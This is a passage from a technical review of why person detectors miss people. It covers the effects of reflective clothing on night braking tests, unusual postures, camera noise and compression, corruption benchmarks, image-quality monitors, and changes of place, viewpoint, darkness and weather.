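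The way the clothing reflects radar is easier to rule out. Radar works the same way by day and by night, and AAA found that workwear did no harm by day. The Accord stopped in all five daytime runs, with warnings at almost the same distances as for standard clothes. Whatever changes at night must therefore come from the light. Of the three IIHS cars, the two that failed, the Honda and the Mazda, had radar, while the Subaru relies on a pair of cameras. A likely reason the radar did not make up for the camera is that radar is good at measuring distance and speed but poor at telling a person from a post, so the software does not brake until the camera confirms a pedestrian. The Subaru's two cameras can measure distance by comparing their views, which may let it react to an obstacle it has not recognised. But the type of sensor does not consistently separate the cars that did well from those that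 did badly. Tesla's cars also work with cameras alone, and the Model 3 coped with AAA's workwear while the Model Y was among the cars that had trouble in ADAC's test.

The detectors may have failed because their training images lacked workwear lit by headlights in the dark, which looks very different from the same clothes in sunshine. If the images had simply lacked people in fluorescent workwear, the detectors would probably have had at least some trouble by day, but AAA found none.

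ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and believes that updates could fix many of the cars already on the road. The Mercedes shows that a current production car can handle these outfits, though both its sensors and its software differ from those of the other cars. The misclassification may come from the training data. At night, most things that shine in headlights are signs, marker posts and barriers. A network trained on thousands of such images, few of them with people in reflective clothing, could reduce its training error by classifying bright bars as roadside equipment. This would be a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues describe, but the track tests don't confirm this hypothesis. Carmakers may also require high confidence before braking, because braking hard for a signpost is dangerous too.

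Kidd and Spivey also suggest that the design of the tests may contribute to the problem. Testing organisations use dummies built to a common specification, and in the standard IIHS test the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A carmaker that tunes its system for such tests may end up with one that recognises the dummy better than it recognises people. ADAC's results fit this explanation, since every car detected the child in dark clothes and nearly all failed once the outfit changed. The evidence from ratings is mixed. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the IIHS night test and still failed to respond to both reflective outfits, but the Forester had the top rating and coped with nearly everything. Kidd and Spivey recommend a wider choice of outfits in official tests, which would reduce the incentive to tune for one of them.

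### An experiment to separate the causes

The track tests establish that some braking systems are sensitive to clothing, but they cannot show that gaps in the training data are the reason, because the cars differ in their cameras, headlights, software and training images all at once. Finding the cause requires keeping one system and changing one thing at a time.

The first stage uses recordings. The experimenter parks the car at fixed distances from a dummy, for example 10, 20 and 30 metres, and records the camera and radar signals for each outfit. Parking removes differences in speed and timing, and a recording allows repeated runs of the software on exactly the same input. Each possible cause then has its own check:

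| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure | Fix the exposure at the value the camera chose for the black outfit | The detector finds the dummy in strips |
| Broken outline | Cover the black cloth between the strips with pale, matt fabric | The detector finds the dummy in strips |
| Radar | Combine the camera recording of the strips with the radar recording of the black outfit | The system now brakes |
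| Low score or wrong label | List every candidate box with its scores, before any threshold | A box fits the dummy but has a low score for "person" |

More than one of these may be true. A broken outline could cause a low score, so the last check shows where in the process the failure occurs, but not why. It is still worth doing first because it takes little effort. The experimenter should also show the frames to a few people, as in the rough check described earlier, to see whether the images contain enough information for new training data to help.

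The second stage tests the training data and requires the ability to retrain the detector. The tester trains three versions of the same design: one on the original images, one on those images plus, say, 5,000 night-time pictures of people in reflective clothing, and one on the original images plus the same number of night-time pictures of people in ordinary clothes. The tester then compares all three on pictures with reflective outfits, people and places that did not appear in any of the training sets.

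Suppose the three versions detect 40, 85 and 45 per cent of the people in reflective clothing (invented figures). The second and third had the same amount of extra night-time data, so the gap between them would show that the clothing in the new pictures made the difference. If both reached 85 per cent, the original detector needed more night-time training data. If neither improved, the cause would more likely lie in the camera or the network's design. Each version needs several training runs, because Feifel and colleagues found that detectors of the same design can differ considerably from one run to the next.

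A success would show that adding data is enough to fix the problem, which is what a developer most needs to know. It would not prove that missing data was the only cause, because more training can also teach a network to handle badly exposed images.

Laboratories without access to a carmaker's software can run both stages on a freely available detector, with a camera mounted behind a windscreen. The results would show whether ordinary person detectors share the weakness, though they would not explain why a Honda fails.

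### Unusual shapes and postures

In ADAC's test, the school bag added reflectors but also changed the child's shape compared with the dark-clothed child. A German school bag is a stiff box that can cover most of a small child's back. Testing two more outfits, reflective clothing without a bag and dark clothing with a plain dark bag, would show whether the reflectors, the shape or the combination mattered.

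Apart from that bag, the tests provide very little information about body shape. AAA's dummy represents an average man, 180 centimetres tall and 51 wide, who walks upright across the road. Roadside workers, the intended wearers of the reflective clothing, spend much of their time kneeling, bending or carrying things. A pedestrian may also use a wheelchair, push a pram or lie on the ground after a fall.

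Some detectors have an upright posture built into them. CSP, a pedestrian detector from 2019, predicts only the height of a person and sets the width of the box at 0.41 times the height. That suits someone who stands or walks. Take a person lying across the road who fills a box 180 pixels wide and 60 high. A box with CSP's proportions and height *h* that shares the same centre overlaps the true box in an area of 0.41*h* × 60 pixels, as long as *h* is at least 60 and the box is no wider than the person. Its IoU is

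24.6*h* / (0.41*h*² + 10,800 − 24.6*h*).

This reaches a maximum of only 0.23, when *h* is about 162, well short of the usual 0.5. Under the standard scoring rules, such a detector misses this person at every confidence threshold, no matter how many pictures of fallen people it trains on. Its designers would have to let it predict the width as well.

YOLO26 and most other general-purpose detectors predict width and height separately, so they have no such limit. Their performance depends instead on what they have learned to recognise. The HitoMi-Cam study tested a camera that finds people by how their clothing reflects different wavelengths of light, rather than by their shape. In that study, a standard detector drew boxes around some simulated people but labelled them as dogs. A plausible reason is that a low, horizontal body with limbs close to the ground looks more like the animals in the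 training photographs than like the people, most of whom stand or sit.

Whether such an error matters depends on the use. A car should also brake for a large dog, so the error may not affect a system that reacts to any large obstacle in the road. A rescue drone that reports only people would fail to report this person. Both cases count as a missed person under the usual score, but a tester can look up the "person" score of the box labelled "dog". If it is only slightly lower than the "dog" score, the operator can recover many of these people by treating any box with a reasonable "person" score as a possible person, though this also causes more false alarms from real dogs.

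The paired method used for masks also works for posture. The tester photographs each person standing, bending, kneeling, sitting and lying down, and compares the detector's results for each posture with those for standing. Kneeling changes a person's shape but also makes them smaller in the image, so the tester also needs pictures of the same person standing far enough away to be as tall in pixels as when kneeling. If the detector finds the distant standing person but misses the kneeling one, the smaller size does not explain the miss. For a road crew, the test should also repeat the kneeling pictures at night in reflective workwear, since a detector that works under each change separately may still fail when they occur together.

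## Camera noise, blur and compression

A person detector can find someone by day and miss the same person, in the same clothes and place, at night. The camera has less light, so the picture is grainy, or blurred if the camera uses a longer exposure, and compression then removes some of the remaining detail. Unlike a mask or a reflective jacket, these faults usually affect everyone in the picture, and an operator can measure them before deploying the detector.

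### Where noise comes from

Each pixel of a camera sensor turns incoming light into electrons, and the camera measures how many have collected by the end of the exposure. Light arrives at random, like raindrops on a paving stone, so two pictures of the same grey wall give slightly different counts in the same pixel. If a pixel collects *N* electrons on average, the count typically varies by about √*N*. This variation, called shot noise, comes from the light itself, and a better sensor can't remove it. The electronics that read out the pixel add read noise, which is the same size in bright and dark areas. The two are independent, so their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a pixel is

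SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²),

where *r* is the read noise in electrons. With a read noise of 3 electrons, a daylight pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has an SNR of 10,000/√10,009, or about 100, so the grain amounts to 1 per cent of the signal. A night-time pixel that collects 25 electrons has an SNR of 25/√34, or about 4.3, and the grain amounts to nearly a quarter of the signal. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, give the same relation in squared form, with an extra term for dark current, the electrons that heat frees in the sensor even when no light falls on it.

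The SNR also varies within a picture. If pixels showing black trousers collect 25 electrons each, pixels showing a white shirt that reflects ten times as much light collect 250 each and have an SNR of about 15.5.

Some noise stays the same from frame to frame. Pixels differ slightly in sensitivity and in the value they give in total darkness, and whole columns can differ because they share electronics. These differences create a faint pattern of dots or stripes, which becomes visible when the camera brightens a dark picture. Averaging several frames reduces shot noise and read noise but not this pattern. Subtracting a picture taken with the lens cap on removes much of it.

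The detector rarely receives the sensor's measurements directly. Most cameras first multiply the signal by a factor called the gain, which the ISO setting controls. This brightens the picture but collects no more light. Each pixel in a typical colour camera records only red, green or blue, so the camera fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, which spreads the noise into small blotches. Denoising software then averages similar pixels, which also removes fine texture and faint edges. Sharpening exaggerates the edges and grain that remain.

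Compression comes last. An encoder for H.264, a common standard for surveillance video, describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. A setting called the quantisation parameter controls the rounding. According to Fang and colleagues, raising it by one unit makes the rounding steps about 12 per cent larger and cuts the data rate by roughly 12 per cent, so six units double the size of the steps and roughly halve the data. Rounding removes the fine patterns first, and with them the detail on small, distant people. Noise makes this worse because grain is unpredictable and takes a lot of data to store, so a camera with a fixed data rate has to round more coarsely at night.

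### Less noise or less blur

A longer exposure collects more electrons but also records more movement. Suppose a pixel collects 2.5 electrons per millisecond, and a person 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high in the picture, so a metre covers 100 pixels. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 140 pixels per second, and someone running at 4 metres per second moves 400.

| Exposure | Electrons per pixel | SNR (read noise 3) | Walker's blur | Runner's blur |
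|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ms | 6 | 1.6 | 0.4 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 10 ms | 25 | 4.3 | 1.4 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 40 ms | 100 | 9.6 | 5.6 pixels | 16 pixels |

A leg is about 15 pixels wide at this scale, so a 40-millisecond exposure smears the runner's legs over more than their own width, while the walker's legs keep a recognisable shape. The best exposure therefore depends on how fast people move, which a camera doesn't account for if it sets exposure by brightness alone. A wider lens opening also collects more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. Adding a lamp avoids both the motion blur and the loss of focus.

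Goyal and colleagues tried to avoid having to choose a single exposure by combining several exposures of the same moment. They simulated noise and motion blur on COCO photographs and on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, then ran a detector on four exposures and averaged its outputs. This scored 24.7 AP on COCO, compared with 21.3 for the best single exposure, and 21.0 on Cityscapes, compared with 18.1. The scores cover all kinds of object, and the detectors had been trained on noisy and blurred images. On a third dataset, REDS, the overall score rose from 30.2 to 36.2, but the score for small objects fell from 20.3 to 14.2, which would be a poor trade for a camera that has to find distant people. The method also requires running the detector once per exposure.

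Denoising or deblurring the images before detection helped very little at best. On COCO, a traditional denoising filter raised the single-exposure score from 21.3 to 21.8 AP, a neural denoiser lowered it to 18.8, and a deblurring network lowered it to 12.4, even though Goyal and colleagues retrained the detector on the processed images each time. Such processing can remove evidence of a person along with the noise, so an image that looks better to a human may be harder for a detector.

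### From grain to missed people

The first layers of a detector respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, and noise creates such differences everywhere. Suppose a person's pixels collect 25 electrons on average and the background's collect 30, a difference of 5. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the difference between one person pixel and one background pixel has a standard deviation of √(34 + 39), or about 8.5 electrons, so a single pair of pixels gives almost no information about where the body ends.

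Averaging over more pixels reduces random variation. If a filter compares the average of 100 pixels on the body with the average of 100 pixels beside it, the variation shrinks tenfold to 0.85, and the difference of 5 stands out. For a distant person, the filter may have only four pixels to average on each side. The variation is then 4.3, barely less than the difference. This is the main reason to expect detectors to miss small and distant people first.

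Neural networks can average in this way because each layer combines the outputs of several neighbouring positions in the layer before. But training on clean images does little to encourage this, since sharp local differences are reliable in those images. The network also suppresses negative values between layers, so positive and negative noise no longer cancel out. Later layers then receive faint edges scattered across walls and sky, and broken edges around people, a combination that was rare in training. This lowers confidence scores, and a distant person who already scored only just above the threshold drops below it with much less noise than someone close by.

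Evidence on size is broadly consistent with this, but not conclusive. Goyal and colleagues tested a detector trained only on clean images on the noisy and blurred COCO images, where it scored 7.7 AP for large objects and 0.2 for small ones. Detectors score lower on small objects in clean images too, so noise accounts for only part of that gap, and on REDS the same detector did no worse on small objects than on large ones. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on 9,650 people in photographs taken with a Sony camera in all kinds of light. It scored 11 AP on people whose boxes covered less than about 14,500 pixels (roughly 77 by 188), 36 on the next size up and 57 on the largest. This shows how hard small people are to detect in general. Neither study tests whether a given amount of noise lowers scores more for small people than for large ones,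 which would require testing the same people at several sizes and noise levels.

### The corruption benchmark

To compare detectors on damaged images, researchers usually damage clean ones by program, because the annotators' boxes then remain valid and every detector faces the same images. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues introduced the standard test of this kind in 2019, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They took over 15 corruptions from an earlier test of image classifiers:

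- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (random black and white dots).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and excess brightness.
- **Digital effects:** reduced contrast, elastic distortion, enlarged pixels and JPEG compression.

A program applies each corruption at five strengths, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test set. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the AP over all of them, and the relative performance (rPC) divides that by the AP on clean images:

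mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP(c, s)

rPC = mPC / AP(clean),

where *c* runs over the corruptions and *s* over the strengths. Suppose detector A has 50 AP on clean images and an mPC of 30, while detector B has 40 and 28. B has the higher ratio, 70 per cent against 60, but A still does better on damaged images. The ratio shows how sensitive a detector is to damage, and the mPC is the better guide to which one to install. Both averages can hide a specific weakness, because a detector that fails in noise can make up for it on frost and fog. An operator with an indoor camera should look at the scores for noise, blur and compression separately.

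Recent detectors still lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a member of the DETR family, on COCO images with these corruptions. All four lost AP steadily and in much the same way as the corruptions got stronger, so changing the architecture alone evidently does not solve the problem. The size of the loss varied considerably between corruptions.

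Son, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness of Person Search against Corruptions*, extended the method to person search, in which a system finds everyone in a scene and then picks out one particular person. They applied 18 corruptions at five strengths to two standard datasets and found existing models highly vulnerable. On a third dataset, a common design called SeqNet kept only 29 per cent of its score on clean images. Combining a corruption-resistant detector with a corruption-resistant matching model did not solve the problem. The scores include matching errors as well as detection errors, so they overstate what a plain person detector would lose. More usefully for detection, corrupting only the background did little harm, while corrupting the people did much more, so most of the damage seems to come from lost detail on the body.

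The fifteen standard corruptions leave out several that surveillance cameras produce. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 23 corruptions, including fixed-pattern noise and H.264 compression. On average across all models and three strengths, blurring the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 98.8 per cent, overexposed highlights by 86.2 per cent, Gaussian noise by 81.5 per cent and shadows by only 11.5 per cent. This order depends partly on the strengths Hasan and Peng chose, since there is no common scale for comparing a "moderate" shadow with "moderate" noise. The order may also differ for a person detector on a doorway camera, because counting models work on tiny heads in dense crowds.

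Two of their other findings probably carry over to detectors. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged ones, so clean-image scores are a poor basis for choosing a model for a noisy camera. Converting a network to 8-bit arithmetic, which developers often do so that it runs on a small device, also changed how the models responded to corruption, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The version to test is therefore the one that will run on the device.

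### Simulated noise and real darkness

The benchmark arguably adds noise at the wrong point. It adds noise to finished photographs, and its basic Gaussian version gives every pixel an independent error of the same typical size. Real noise arises on the sensor, where it depends on each pixel's brightness. Denoising, sharpening and compression then make it blotchy, and it can resemble fabric or foliage. A detector could cope well with one kind of noise and badly with the other.

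Pais and colleagues tested a more careful simulation. They started with raw files, which hold the sensor's unprocessed measurements, and converted the pixel values into electrons. They then reduced the number of electrons in well-lit pictures to the level in real night pictures, added the random variation that so few electrons would have, and converted the electrons back into pixel values at the gain the camera had used at night. For comparison, they also darkened the pictures evenly without adding noise. They matched each person in a well-lit picture with a real person of similar size in a dark one, and repeated the test three times with 500 pairs. The table gives the average AP with its standard deviation, and the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

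| Pictures | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real dark pictures | 30 ± 2 | 63 |
| Simulated, with sensor noise | 31 ± 1 | 62 |
| Darkened evenly, gain raised | 33 ± 1 | 65 |
| Darkened evenly, gain unchanged | 26 ± 1 | 51 |

The simulation with sensor noise came closest to the real pictures. This is encouraging, but adding the noise changed the score by only 2 points, so a somewhat inaccurate noise model might also have passed the test. When the test required a tighter fit between boxes, the simulated pictures gave higher scores than the real ones. Pais and colleagues suggest that annotators may have drawn less accurate boxes on dark pictures, which would lower the scores on real pictures for reasons unrelated to the noise.

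The gain made more difference than the noise, and a second experiment shows this more clearly. Pais and colleagues darkened pictures of 500 brightly lit people step by step, once with the gain unchanged and once with the gain raised to compensate.

| Average electrons per pixel in the person's box | AP, gain unchanged | AP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,697 | 30 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 25 | 15 | 27 |
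| 11 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

Gain multiplies signal and noise alike, so at 11 electrons both versions contain about the same information, yet the detector scored four times as high on the brighter one. Most of the loss in the middle column therefore comes from the images being much darker than the training images, and multiplying the pixel values would recover a large part of it. Only the decline in the right-hand column, about a third from top to bottom, reflects noise that brightening cannot undo. An operator whose detector fails at night should check image brightness before blaming the sensor.

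In the real photographs, which the camera itself had brightened, AP stayed between 28 and 35 at every light level. This doesn't show that noise is harmless to detectors in general, because the detector had trained on raw pictures that included real dark scenes, and all the pictures came from one good camera. The detector also worked on raw data, so the experiment doesn't validate the usual practice of adding noise to finished photographs. For a camera that delivers only compressed video, the standard benchmark can reveal a weakness, but measuring a reliable miss rate requires real night recordings from that camera.

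### Unequal effects on different people

Noise and other image damage affect some groups of people more than others, at least in face detection. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested three commercial face detectors (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three research models. It applied the 15 standard corruptions at five strengths to 66,662 photographs from four collections, producing five million images, and compared each detector's output on the damaged pictures with its output on the clean ones.

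For every detector and collection, damage changed the output more for the oldest people than for middle-aged people. It changed the output more for people who looked male in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and more for those who looked female in four. In the one collection that also had labels for skin type and lighting, all six detectors were less stable for people with darker skin, and five of the six were less stable for people in dim light. The gaps were about as large in the commercial products as in the research models.

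The causes of these gaps are uncertain. Darker skin reflects less light, so a camera collects fewer electrons from it and records it with a lower signal-to-noise ratio. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dooley and colleagues damaged the photographs after they were taken. The same amount of added noise may still hide facial detail sooner where contrast is already low. They also found that the gap between skin types disappeared in dim pictures, which brightness alone does not easily explain. For the gap between men and women, they suggest that longer hair may make a head look larger, but they had no data to test this.

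The method treats the detector's output on the clean picture as correct, so it never counts a face the detector already misses there as a loss. A group that the detector handles badly even in clean pictures could therefore look stable. The figures also combine noise with blur, weather and digital effects. The hardest corruption was noise for most of the detectors on one collection and zoom blur for all of them on two others.

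Person detectors may not have the same gaps, because clothing covers most of the body. Based on the physics, contrast between a person and the background probably matters most, so someone in dark clothes on an unlit street would be at a disadvantage whatever their skin colour. Testing this requires scoring detections against boxes drawn by annotators, rather than against the detector's output on clean images, and calculating a separate miss rate for each group at each noise level.

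### Measuring a camera's noise

An operator can measure the noise of a particular camera in an afternoon if it can save raw files. Pais and colleagues describe the value *y* that a pixel outputs as

*y* = *gx* + *b* + ε,

where *x* is the number of electrons, *g* is the gain, *b* is the black level (the value the pixel gives without light) and ε is the read noise. Manufacturers sometimes publish these values. Otherwise, two kinds of picture are enough to find them.

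The operator first fixes the gain, switches off automatic exposure and takes several short exposures with the lens cap on. Their average is *b*. The operator then points the camera at an evenly lit grey card, slightly out of focus, and takes two identical pictures at each of about eight light levels. Subtracting one picture of each pair from the other cancels the fixed pattern and any unevenness in the lighting, and half the variance of the difference is the variance of the noise in one picture. Because the variance of shot noise equals the number of electrons, it follows that

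variance = *g* × (average − *b*) + (read noise in output units)².

Plotted against brightness, the variance forms a straight line whose slope is the gain and whose value at black is the read noise squared. Suppose the variance is 136 in a patch that averages 50 units above black, and 20,036 in one that averages 10,000 above. The slope is 19,900/9,950, or 2 units per electron. Subtracting 2 × 50 from 136 leaves 36, so the read noise is 6 units, or 3 electrons. The darker patch collected 25 electrons per pixel and has the SNR of 4.3 worked out above. The operator can then photograph people at the site at night, convert their pixel values into electrons, and simulate that light level on well-lit raw pictures that already have annotations. The operator needs to repeat the measurement at each gain setting the camera uses.

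Many surveillance cameras output only compressed video, for which this formula does not hold. A tester can still place a dummy in the scene, record a few hundred frames without any movement, and run the detector on each. If it finds the dummy in every frame by day but in only 70 per cent of them at night, something about the night images lowers the score to around the threshold. Brightening the night frames in software and running the detector again shows whether darkness alone is responsible. The variation of each pixel over time also gives a rough estimate of the noise, but the estimate is usually too low because video encoders save data by copying still areas from one frame to the next.

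### Monitors that flag bad images

Conditions change after installation, such as when a lamp fails, a lens slips out of focus, or a weak network connection forces heavier compression. The detector's confidence scores are a poor warning of this because an image too damaged for the detector to find anyone produces few boxes or none, as an empty street does.

Becker and colleagues built a monitor that checks the quality of the image itself. A small network takes features from a detector's backbone and turns each image into a list of numbers. In training, they damaged pairs of different photographs with the same mixture of blur, noise, compression and other faults, and taught the network to give both photographs similar lists, so it learned to represent the damage and largely ignore the subject. The warning score is the distance between an image's list and the average list for clean images. The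 monitor doesn't change the detector.

They used AUROC to measure how well this score separates clean COCO images from damaged ones. AUROC is the chance that a random damaged image gets a higher warning score than a random clean one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The table compares their monitor with the best-performing alternatives of three other kinds.

| Warning signal | Lightest damage | Strongest damage |
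|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' monitor, on YOLOv10 | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| Features of ARNIQA, an image-quality model | 73.6% | 85.7% |
| General statistics of YOLOv10's features | 64.4% | 86.2% |
| Confidence scores of another detector, RetinaNet | 52.9% | 77.7% |

The monitor also worked on five collections of street and drone images without further training. It did less well in real bad weather, with values between 64 and 91 per cent. These rose to between 72 and 97 per cent when its training included simulated weather.

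To use such a monitor, the operator records clean images from the installed camera and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them trigger a warning. That share must be very small for video. A camera running at 25 frames per second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a false-warning rate of 1 per cent would mean 900 false warnings an hour. Warning only when most frames within, say, ten seconds exceed the threshold removes many of these, and the delay matters little when the fault is a dirty lens or a broken lamp. The operator may need to set a new threshold for a new camera.

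A high score means that the image is unusual, but the detector may still find everyone in it. The detector can also miss people when the score is low, because the score does not account for masks, odd postures or unfamiliar places. The score's usefulness therefore depends on how closely it tracks actual misses at the site. The operator can check this by labelling a few hundred frames across the range of scores and calculating the miss rate in each part of the range. If misses become common above a certain score, that score is a sensible threshold for switching on a lamp, slowing the vehicle or handing the camera over to a human observer.

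## New places, viewpoints, darkness and weather

Even when the camera works perfectly, a detector can perform poorly if the scene differs from those in its training data. Moving a detector to another site usually changes the background, the people, the camera's height and angle, the light and the weather all at once.

### A new place

A new place changes what surrounds people, how close together they stand and what they wear. *ContextShift* found that unfamiliar backgrounds can stop a detector from forming well-placed candidate boxes. These backgrounds also contain new objects that resemble people. In denser crowds, people hide more of each other's bodies. Clothing varies with climate and work, and a long robe or heavy coat hides the gap between the legs.

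The number of false alarms can change as much as the number of misses. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a small YOLO detector on aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. They set its threshold at one location to give 0.5 false alarms per image, then tested it at 15 locations absent from its training data. In two runs it produced 0.87 and 1.70 false alarms per image, or 1.7 and 3.4 times the target. An operator who measured only the miss rate would overlook this increase, because a detector that draws more boxes also tends to find more people.

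Detectors can perform much worse in real searches than on standard collections. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 video frames from the search for a missing person. The detector had found 84 per cent of people in HERIDAL, the standard mountain collection. In the real search it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. Some of the video came from low, oblique flights, so the viewpoint differed as well as the place.

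### A new viewpoint

Raising a camera changes both the shape and the size of people in the image. Take a standing person as a block 1.7 metres tall, 0.5 wide and 0.3 deep. For a distant camera that looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, the height of the person in the image is proportional to

1.7 cos θ + 0.3 sin θ.

A person 1.7 m tall has an apparent height of 1.7 m in a level view, 1.6 m when the camera looks down at 30 degrees, 1.1 m at 60 degrees and 0.3 m from directly above, while the apparent width stays at 0.5 m. From directly above, the person looks wider than they are high, and the shoulders hide the legs. A higher camera is also further away, and at a fixed angle, doubling its height halves the size of everyone in the picture.

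Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, ran a version of YOLOv8 on video from fixed, elevated cameras. With images 1,280 pixels across, it found 43 per cent of pedestrians in one scene, 26 per cent in another and 9 per cent in a nearly overhead view, though they checked only six frames of that view. At the default of 640 pixels, it found almost nobody. A larger input does not change the camera angle, so the pedestrians' small apparent size must explain much of the failure.

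*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System* (2026) also addresses apparent size, by simulating camera positions for a road about 12 metres wide. It reports the best detection, 90.6 per cent, with the camera 1.5 metres up and pointing steeply downwards, and a decline at heights above 5 metres. The paper attributes this to apparent size, so the best position may be different for a detector that has rarely trained on views from above.

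In the round image from an overhead fisheye camera, people near the edge have their feet towards the centre, so they can appear upright, sideways or upside down. *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025) converts the image into a panorama, where people are upright again, and reports better results than methods that use the fisheye image directly. Correcting the geometry this way may take less work than photographing people in every orientation.

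### A model tied to one camera layout

Some systems combine several cameras that film the same area, so that a person hidden from one is visible to another. A neural network projects features from each camera onto a map of the ground and marks where people stand. In *Bringing Generalization to Deep Multi-View Pedestrian Detection*, Vora, Dutta and colleagues (2023) tested how well such systems work when the camera positions change. They used WildTrack, a 200-second recording from seven fixed cameras, and trained each model on four of them. The scores below start at 100 and subtract misses and false alarms, both as a percentage of the number of people present.

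| Model | Trained on cameras 2, 4, 5, 6: same cameras | Cameras 1, 3, 5, 7 | Trained on cameras 1, 3, 5, 7: same cameras | Cameras 2, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDet | 85.2 | 43.2 | 78.2 | 27.8 |
| MVDeTr | 75.4 | 41.7 | 72.5 | 5.6 |
| SHOT | 81.9 | 51.4 | 79.7 | 15.3 |
| Vora and colleagues | 84.0 | 75.1 | 80.8 | 62.6 |

The place, the light and even one of the four cameras stayed the same. The three older models, from 2020 and 2021, had learned separate weights for each camera's position in the input, which were of little use for another view. Vora and colleagues instead averaged the cameras' features and left out one camera at random in each training step. This removed most of the drop in performance. The usual test on WildTrack could not reveal the problem because it uses the same cameras throughout, with the first three minutes for training and the last 20 seconds for testing.

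### Darkness

Daylight reaches a person from many directions, but at night the light comes from a few lamps, and their position determines what the camera records. Low-beam headlamps light the legs first. A lamp behind the person leaves a dark silhouette, and an oncoming car's headlights can spread glare over everything near them. Between the extremes of a brightly lit person and a silhouette, the body is as bright as the background and its outline disappears, even if the picture is well exposed overall. The lighting at which this happens depends on clothing, which is one reason the night-time braking tests gave such varied results.

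George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on detectors in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They used day and night images from one collection, EuroCity Persons, so the annotation rules were the same for both. They trained two detectors on daytime images, tested them, and then trained them further on 4,000 real night images. The table gives log-average miss rates.

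| Detector | Test | Mostly visible people | Small people | Partly hidden people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron | Day | 4% | 10% | 24% | 14% |
| Pedestron | Night | 11% | 17% | 31% | 20% |
| Pedestron, with night training | Night | 7% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| YOLO26 | Day | 4% | 11% | 22% | 15% |
| YOLO26 | Night | 10% | 17% | 36% | 19% |
| YOLO26, with night training | Night | 7% | 13% | 28% | 16% |

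Training on night images closed most of the overall gap, so a lack of such images had caused much of it. The miss rate for mostly visible people was still well above the daytime rate. More night training images might reduce it further, or pictures taken at night may contain less information.

### Haze, rain and snow

Haze has a simple model. If *J* is the brightness of a surface in clear air, *A* the brightness of the haze and *t* the share of light that gets through, the camera records

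*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*).

Haze multiplies the difference in brightness between a person and a background at about the same distance by *t*, the fraction of light that gets through. In even haze that lets through half the light over 50 metres, a quarter gets through over 100 metres, so distant people fade first. Rain adds streaks, drops on the lens and reflections on wet ground, and umbrellas cover people's heads and shoulders. Falling snow hides small parts of the body, but snow on the ground gives dark coats a plain, pale background.

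Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them on real images taken in bad weather and at night from the separate ACDC dataset. The table shows how far AP for people fell across the five detectors, along with recall and precision for one, YOLO11m.

| Condition | Fall in AP, five detectors | Recall, YOLO11m | Precision, YOLO11m |
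|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | 55% | 75% |
| Snow | 1–11% | 47% | 81% |
| Fog | 9–13% | 45% | 72% |
| Rain | 21–27% | 42% | 72% |
| Night | 35–49% | 36% | 74% |

Precision hardly changed at night, so the detector's additional errors were mostly missed people rather than false boxes. Mahin and colleagues had no clear-weather test on ACDC, so the place and the camera changed along with the weather. Those changes should affect all four conditions similarly, so the gap between fog and night is better evidence than the fall from the clear-day score. The fog figures also rest on only 238 people. Such small samples are common. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one established dataset of real fog has 101 images.

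### AegisBench: search drones in simulated disasters

Simulation can vary conditions while keeping the scene fixed. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) applied nine simulated conditions at three strengths to two collections of aerial search images: HERIDAL, with images of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and SARD, here reduced to 640 by 640. It tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, for a total of 168 combinations including the clean images. It set each detector's threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as a drone operator would have to. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the strongest level.

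| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Glare from water | 61.4–68.2% | 62.9–66.6% |
| Standing flood water | 32.6–47.2% | 45.9–49.5% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Firelight and haze | 8.6–40.1% | 9.9–40.7% |
| Muddy water | 2.4–16.3% | 7.4–19.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 32.9–47.8% |
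| Low light | 0% | 0% |

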